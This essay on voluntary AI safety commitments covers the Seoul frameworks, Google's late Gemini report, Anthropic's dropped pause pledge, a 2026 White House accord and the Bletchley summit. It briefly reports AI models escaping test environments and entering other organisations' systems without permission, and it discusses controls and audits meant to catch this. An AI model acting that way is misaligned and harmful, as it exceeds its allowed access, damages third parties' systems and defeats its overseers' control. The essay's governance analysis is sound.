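More than half of the original signatories, including all the leading American developers, published the frameworks they had promised. That is a better record than critics of voluntary codes might have predicted, but the task was fairly easy and had a fixed deadline, and everyone could see who missed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also written frameworks before or around the time they signed. The commitments are more likely to have made a difference at companies such as Naver, G42 and Amazon, which published theirs afterwards.

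### How reviewers graded the frameworks

Two organisations have graded the frameworks' content. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, adapted principles from established high-risk industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. On each criterion, 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject and 100% means exemplary practice (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

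The Future of Life Institute uses letter grades from a panel of seven experts, each of whom marks the subjects they know. The table compares SaferAI's scores from July 2025 with the institute's safety framework grades from a year later.

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
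| Meta | 22% | C- |
| xAI | 18% | D |
| Z.ai (signed, no framework) | – | D- |
| Mistral AI (signed, no framework) | – | F |

The scales are too different to show whether the frameworks improved over the year. The two sets of ratings are also not fully independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, which may make its standards stricter than a government's. Still, both reviewers ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and found them far from good.

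The panel's specific complaints are more useful than its grades because readers can check them against the Seoul text. Companies promised thresholds clear enough to tell when a model has crossed one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, found that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. In July 2026 the panel again found few numerical thresholds. Companies also promised explicit processes for a model that reaches a threshold. xAI signed that promise, but the panel found nothing in its framework that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which was one of the main things a framework was for.

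Anthropic has conceded that its thresholds are hard to apply. Its account of the 2026 revision says that its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. If Anthropic can't tell with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders have little chance of catching a breach.

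### Whether companies follow their frameworks

There is much less evidence on this question, and most of it comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. The institute relied on public documents and a questionnaire, which xAI did not return. It says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

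OpenAI disclosed to the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before deployment but don't specify whether internal use counts. OpenAI can say that it tested before public release. But a model that staff use widely can already cause harm if it leaks or behaves badly, so the institute's reviewers had good reason to treat the gap as a weakness.

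A framework can also be so permissive that a company complies with it whatever the company decides. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI would still comply if it released a model against the group's advice.

Promises are easier to check if they involve somebody outside the company. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute knew whether it had received a model, but nobody outside a company has the same direct knowledge of whether it applied its own threshold honestly.

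### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google made its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, available to anyone for free. At the time, it did not publish a model card, its usual report on a model's abilities and tests, or any other information about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published the card because it considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI.

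Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google, by not publishing the model card, had broken promises it made to the White House and at an international summit the year before. Biden's executive order on AI was no longer in force by then, but nobody had cancelled the companies' commitments. Google published a short card with only a brief section on safety 22 days after releasing the model. It published a 17-page version with details of the tests on 28 April, almost five weeks after the release.

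In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson had already told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged was "inaccurate", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a summary of Nolan's article.

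Google's explanation is weak because neither promise makes an exception for experimental models, and a model that anyone can use for free has been released, even if it is labelled experimental. The White House commitments almost certainly covered this model, since Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

The critics' case also has a weakness, because neither promise sets a deadline for the report. Google could argue that it delivered what it promised, only slowly. A late report also does not prove that the tests were late. The Seoul text requires companies to assess the risks before deployment, and Google may have done so.

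The critics have a stronger case about who did the testing. Companies promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. In its longer card, Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so readers could not tell whether the UK's AI Security Institute or any other government body had examined the model.

The delay mattered because Google's tests had found significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking. People who defend computer networks would have wanted to know that in March. The episode also shows how quickly a compliance score can go out of date. Wang and colleagues had given Google 86% for public reporting, based on evidence that ended three months before the release.

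Google published its report late and left out information about testers that the promise specifically mentions. It is fair to call the omission a violation. It is more accurate to say that the delay broke the spirit of the promise, because the commitments set no deadline.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic made a more serious promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more capable models required higher levels. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate safeguards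 were in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept its commitment to its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, but turned other promises into recommendations for the whole industry. These included protecting model weights from theft by hostile states and producing a strong argument that risks are under control when models can automate much of AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make such an argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy has no threshold at that level.

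In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any unusually risky internal ones. Each report will explain why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Outside experts will review the reports in certain cases, although Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require this. A third party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

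Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides competition. It said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. GovAI adds that if crossing a threshold meant an expensive pause, staff had an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

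The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Defenders can point to a footnote in the old policy. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example to stop a reckless actor from causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In principle, the pause had been conditional for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it. But GovAI points out that many people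 thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The footnote is a reasonable legal defence, but it doesn't help much with trust, because a company that benefits from a headline promise should expect people to hold it to that promise.

GovAI's reviewers began with a negative view and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic if it could not build the required safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid it, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third, thinking it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

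This is a good argument for telling the truth in 2026, but it also suggests that the 2023 promise was worth less than it appeared. A promise to stop matters because the company may later prefer to continue. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached the higher levels, which is more honest than reaching the trigger and continuing anyway, but the public loses the same protection.

Anthropic did keep part of its policy by turning on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop the safeguards, and that it could do so alone "at reasonable costs". This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary framework can change a company's behaviour, although it comes from the company itself. It also fits the critics' prediction that companies keep such promises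 while they are easy to keep.

Whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments depends on the sentence about approaches that "may evolve". That sentence refers to all eight numbered commitments, including the one not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. Read literally, it let Anthropic drop its pause commitment as long as it published the change and its reasons, which it did. But the same reading would let every signatory abandon the promise that the British government had advertised most prominently, just by publishing a blog post. The governments that agreed the text probably did not intend that.

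Anthropic has kept revising the policy. It lists three more versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* shows a fourth, version 3.4. Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties in places such as California, so it can change its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it has told regulators.

### The other developers' pause commitments

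In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned commitments to stop. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. SaferAI had already given both Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores in July 2025 than in its first ratings in October 2024.

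Clauses about competitors also make compliance harder to judge. If one developer drops a safeguard and its rivals use such clauses to drop it too, each can truthfully say it followed its framework. A reviewer who checked only whether companies followed their current policies would report full compliance, even though none of them still had the safeguard.

By the time the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers depend on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. No company has offered to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

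## The White House accord of 2026 and what an independent audit would need

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page text on how developers should control their most capable models. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. Like Canada's code, the accord includes an outside audit but does not specify what the audit would consist of.

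### The incidents behind the accord

In the months before the signing, three of the six companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions an incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

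Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives had asked for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI staff saw the danger but could not get anyone senior to act on it.

In September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow frontier development, and other developers supported the idea. The administration did not want to legislate. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to make safety reviews mandatory. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that new technology had made the House's earlier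 AI proposals obsolete.

### The four steps

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, carries most of the accord's wording. It describes "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber-security, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
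2. **Internal monitoring.** The company gives a team the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** The company works with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

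The board committee is the most useful addition for a failure like the one reported at OpenAI, because worried staff could take their concerns to it without going through executives. It will work less well where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could remove a director who opposes him on safety.

The accord is narrower than the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, which also covered subjects such as watermarks and the theft of model weights. It also lacks the promise companies made in Seoul not to release a model whose risks they cannot control. Unless its directors objected, a company could carry out all four steps, learn that its model was dangerous and still release it without breaking the accord.

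Connor Martin used to help run the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks, where his team negotiated binding agreements with companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove a breach of them. He finds the word "will" only once, where the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

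Martin's reading is slightly too harsh. The text also ends with a promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, although the companies gave no date when they made that promise.

Only five of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 signed the new accord. The sixth signatory, xAI, had not joined in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both made the 2023 commitments and develop their own models. No foreign developer signed either.

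The accord had some support from outside the industry. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what they agreed to.

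### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which ordinarily means that the signatories have given their word and deserve blame if they break it, but no court will make them keep it. Johnson similarly described the accord as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments. Trump, however, also expected the companies to police each other, and said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

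Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures but little opportunity. Google can test a model that OpenAI has released, but it can't see OpenAI's alarms, incident records or board papers. The regular meetings might help if companies shared such information, but sharing it could raise antitrust problems. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could cooperate on safety. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Martin suggests that Trump's signature could be read as a sign that federal enforcers would tolerate such cooperation. That would be weak protection, because states and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

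Reputation gives the companies some reason to keep their word. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no law required it to. But the commercial pressure is strong. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. He argues that the accord does not change the incentive to race ahead.

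Companies may still be legally liable for false claims about their compliance with the accord. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. If a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue without having to show that the accord was binding.

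A company that never hires an auditor and says nothing would be harder to sue. The case would have to rest on the argument that the accord itself was a misleading statement to customers. One line in it would support that argument, since it presents the four layers as giving "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. The company would reply that it had only said what it believed companies should do.

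Trump told reporters that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. The omission does not change the FTC's powers, and state attorneys general can enforce their own laws without a president's permission. In California, SB 53 already forbids large developers from making false statements about how they follow their safety frameworks. If one of these developers wrote the accord's audit into its framework, the law would also cover false statements about whether it had kept that commitment.

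Investors can also sue a company over materially false or misleading statements in a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Anthropic had prepared such a prospectus and warned in it of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which they call puffery, so a sentence such as "we take safety seriously" carries much less risk than a statement of fact such as "we have hired an external auditor". As under SB 53, a company can therefore lower its legal risk by keeping its promises vague.

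*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm expects the Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January 2027 to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and ask how developers test models before release. A chief executive who signed the accord may then have to explain under oath what the company did to fulfill it.

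The accord could also matter in lawsuits over harm. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and it may consider common industry practice. If six leading developers have said in writing that outside audits are critical, a developer without one looks less careful. This argument could even be used against Amazon or Microsoft. But it helps only victims who already have a good claim, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability for harm by AI agents, especially the liability of the underlying models' developers. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may narrow those gaps. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer intrusion and argue that OpenAI cannot use its model's autonomy as an excuse.

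### The deadlines agreed in December

Trump set up a task force to oversee the accord and named it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column of this table gives the main gap in each deadline.

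| Deadline | Commitment | What the companies can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, and for what work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far away the dates in it are |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is |
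| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether to meet on time, since this is only an aim |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no date for publishing any results or for the standards the companies agreed to develop together.

The deadlines are in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the two will have to sign a contract without knowing exactly what the auditor will check. The directors are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. They will probably have no audit report by then and will have to rely on what the company's own staff tell them.

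The description of the auditor's job has also changed. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor and the internal team are to "monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, or it could mean testing the models themselves, which takes different skills from checking procedures and is much closer to what the public cares about.

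Even so, the deadlines are an improvement, because in September nobody could have said what would count as a breach. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is.

### What makes an audit independent

An audit is independent if the auditor can learn enough to find any problems, can report them without being punished, and can make sure the findings reach someone with a stake in them. This depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, what they may see, who reads the result, and what happens to an auditor who does the job badly.

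Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

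Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many auditors to draw from. It would be easier to have a board committee hire the auditor, as American law has required for the financial accounts of listed companies since 2002. The accord already creates a suitable committee, but only to receive the auditor's reports.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer gives its engineers 24 hours to review every alert about a model trying to leave its test environment. The auditor samples 200 alerts, finds that engineers reviewed 198 on time, and gives the developer a good report for 99% compliance. But a model that breaks out can attack another company's servers within minutes, so a 24-hour deadline would be far too slow even if engineers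 always met it.

The minimum standards due in January will not solve this problem if each company writes its own. Standards shared by all six would be better, although companies that set them together may settle on what the least careful of them already does. The government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could help, but none of the accord's four steps mentions it. WilmerHale notes that the center is the former US AI Safety Institute, renamed twice.

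The accord does not specify what the auditor may see. To judge controls on a model that is still in training, an auditor would need logs of what the model did, the company's records of earlier incidents, and private conversations with staff. Testing the model properly may also require a version without its usual safeguards, because they can hide its capabilities. A company that provided only written policies and a few interviews would still comply with the accord.

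Trump doubted that outsiders could do such work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters, because they are so complex. He was arguing against regulation, but the same objection applies to the external auditor in the accord he had just signed. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues instead that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both positions are partly right. An outsider can establish whether a company ran its tests, kept its logs and responded to its alarms, but even the people who built a model would find it much harder to establish whether it is safe. An honest auditor would state which of these the audit covered.

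Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. Nobody has to publish the report, or even disclose that it was critical, so the public would learn of a bad result only through a leak, a lawsuit or a subpoena. Some details, such as weak points in the controls, would have to stay secret. Financial auditors face a similar problem, and they publish a short opinion but keep their working papers private. An AI auditor could likewise publish a short opinion that names the models audited, the standard used and any serious problem the company had not fixed.

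A financial auditor who approves false accounts can face lawsuits from investors, and a public board inspects the work of American audit firms. The accord creates no penalty for a careless AI auditor. The audited company could sue for breach of contract, but it would have no reason to if it wanted an easy audit. The people most likely to suffer from a bad audit, such as the owners of a hacked system, have no contract with the auditor.

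Strict liability for auditors would cause its own problems. Some of the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models are small non-profits, which could not survive one large claim. Insurers and big accountancy firms could bear the risk, but they have less experience with these models and might protect themselves by qualifying their reports so heavily that readers would learn little. An official body that inspects auditors and can bar those that do poor work would be a more practical way to start.

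In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and says the accord has a giant loophole. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Stricter rules on who may audit AI companies would probably bring her firm business and keep out cheaper competitors. Her question is still a good one, but firms that hope to do the audits should not be the only ones to answer it.

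### The June order and the export controls

The accord followed an earlier arrangement that was also voluntary on paper. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* says the scheme depends on developers volunteering their models for testing, and that its effectiveness was uncertain because it was unclear what they would get in return.

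On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American firms may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A request is voluntary if the company can refuse and expect the same treatment as before. After June, no developer could be sure of that. Even a small risk of worse treatment could make refusing more expensive than agreeing, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 million a day, and giving officials early access costs $5 million in staff time and delays. A 19-day withdrawal, as long as Anthropic's, would cost $190 million. If the developer thinks refusing would raise the chance of such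 a withdrawal by three percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $5.7 million, which is more than the cost of giving access. Officials would not need to threaten anyone, because every developer would remember what happened to Anthropic.

It is reasonable to argue that a government with good evidence that a model is dangerous should be able to stop its release. Self-regulation in American nuclear plants worked partly because a regulator could shut a plant down. But that regulator worked under a statute written for the purpose, with rules that operators could read in advance. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, under an act that sets out companies' duties and under its own published procedures. Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

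The administration could make its requests more convincingly voluntary by publishing its grounds for blocking a model and promising that a developer's refusal to share one would not be among them. Instead, in early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore have to guess what the government wants and what it would do if they refused.

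The same uncertainty affects the September accord. Amodei signed it alongside the president whose administration had forced his company to withdraw its models, less than three months after the company got them back. Amazon and Microsoft did not join, and the accord has no penalty for staying out. It also does not make a company's freedom to release models depend on its audit. If the Commerce Department blocked a model because its developer had missed one of the December deadlines, the accord would become binding in practice without a vote in Congress.

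## What multi-stakeholder means: the Bletchley Park summit

One government and six companies agreed to the White House accord of September 2026. The AI summits brought together a much wider group. Ministers from more than two dozen countries came to Bletchley Park in November 2023, along with companies, academics and campaign groups. Such meetings are usually called multi-stakeholder, but participants from outside government can have a lot of influence or almost none.

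### Multi-stakeholder, multilateral and consultation

A process is multi-stakeholder if companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Civil society means organisations that are neither governmental nor commercial, such as charities, trade unions and campaign groups. In a multilateral process, only governments are members and only they decide. In a consultation, a government asks outsiders for their views and then decides by itself. Canada, for example, heard from 92 respondents about its voluntary code, but its officials decided the wording.

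Governments use these words loosely. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) includes the OECD among multi-stakeholder organisations. The OECD takes advice from business and trade unions, but all its members are governments, so it is multilateral by the definition above.

Three questions help to show how much influence outsiders have:

1. Whom does the host invite?
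2. Who can shape the text?
3. Who signs it?

Suppose ten governments, ten companies and a federation of trade unions meet to agree a statement on testing AI models. If the governments arrive with a finished text and the others only give speeches about it, the decision is multilateral, regardless of how many other groups attend. If the companies can get a sentence removed but the unions can't, the negotiation is between the governments and the companies, and the unions are only observers.

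### Why invite companies at all?

Supporters of the format argue that no single group has everything needed to make AI safer. Companies have the models and know the most about them. Governments have the authority to make rules. Everyone else lives with the effects, and a nurse or a union official may notice problems that ministers and engineers miss.

Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, a GovAI article written before the Paris summit, adds that the format can produce results that other meetings can't. It cites the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, which it says could not have come from a state-focused venue such as the G7 or G20. That may be true of the G7, but the White House had already obtained promises from seven companies without a summit, and Seoul mainly added companies from outside the United States.

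The main objection is that the format gives companies a say over their own rules. Before the Bletchley summit was announced, three AI companies had helped persuade the British government to host it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in May 2023 and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the following month. The idea was older, as a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London in 2018. All three companies were later on the guest list.

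Companies' knowledge is a good reason to include them in the discussions, but a weaker reason to let them edit the text, because a government can ask for information in a consultation or demand it by law, as the European Commission now does. But a company has to accept the wording of a voluntary promise before it will sign, so companies have the most influence over the texts that are supposed to restrain them.

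Velasco suggests giving each group equal representation on the committees that plan the summits, while governments keep the final decision. This would help smaller organisations, but someone would still have to choose which charities and unions speak for the public.

### How the UK planned the summit

The UK government set five objectives:

1. Reach a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need for action.
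2. Agree how countries would continue to work together on frontier AI safety.
3. Identify measures that individual organisations should take.
4. Find areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate models and develop standards.
5. Show how safe development would allow people to use AI for good around the world.

The summit concentrated on two kinds of risk. Misuse means somebody uses a model to do harm, for example in a cyber attack or to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control means an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. The UK government said it did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them.

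Before the summit, the UK government and its partners consulted hundreds of people and organisations at 24 events, including businesses, academics and charities, but some of this consultation came late. The government published its objectives on 4 September and its programme on 16 October. Two of the four official partner events took place after the programme came out, including one at the Royal Society a week before the summit, so their participants had little chance of changing the agenda.

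The consultation may still have had some effect. One of its themes was the need for a clearer picture of the evidence on AI risks, and at the summit countries agreed to support a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. But the government might already have planned that report.

### Who was on the guest list

The UK government published its list of invited organisations on the eve of the summit.

| Type of guest | Number | Examples |
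|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences, RAND |
| Industry | 40 | Alibaba, Anthropic, Nvidia, Palantir |
| Governments, besides the UK | 27 | Brazil, China, Kenya, United States |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe |

Academia and civil society was the largest category, but a loose one. It included the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati developer that later signed the companies' commitments in Seoul. Many of the others were universities. The list included no trade unions. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States.

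According to the UK government's programme, guests from all these groups joined eight roundtables on the first day. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary met ministers from other countries separately.

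### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with the names of 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand was on the summit's guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024.

The governments agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cyber-security and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They said this was partly because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict. They also affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing.

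The governments then agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies in response, such as tests and more transparency from developers. They recognised that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. They also agreed to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration's only commitment with a date is the next meeting. The declaration does not specify how dangerous a model must be before governments act, or what they should do. China, the United States and the EU could therefore all endorse it without changing their laws. That makes it weak as regulation, but its purpose was to get governments with very different systems to acknowledge the same risks.

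### China's part

Whether to invite China was one of the organisers' hardest decisions. According to Ritchie and colleagues, hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed it, while Sunak's team thought that an agreement without China would mean far less. Nobody was sure that Beijing would accept, but it sent a delegation and endorsed the Declaration. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also on the guest list.

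The statement on safety testing published the next day does not list China. The governments it listed planned to work with others that had "aligned interests", a phrase that probably excluded China. Governments need much more trust to share test results on a model's ability to help with cyber attacks than to agree that such attacks are dangerous.

### The statement on safety testing

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

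They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release. They planned to share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where companies would release the models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to run such tests.

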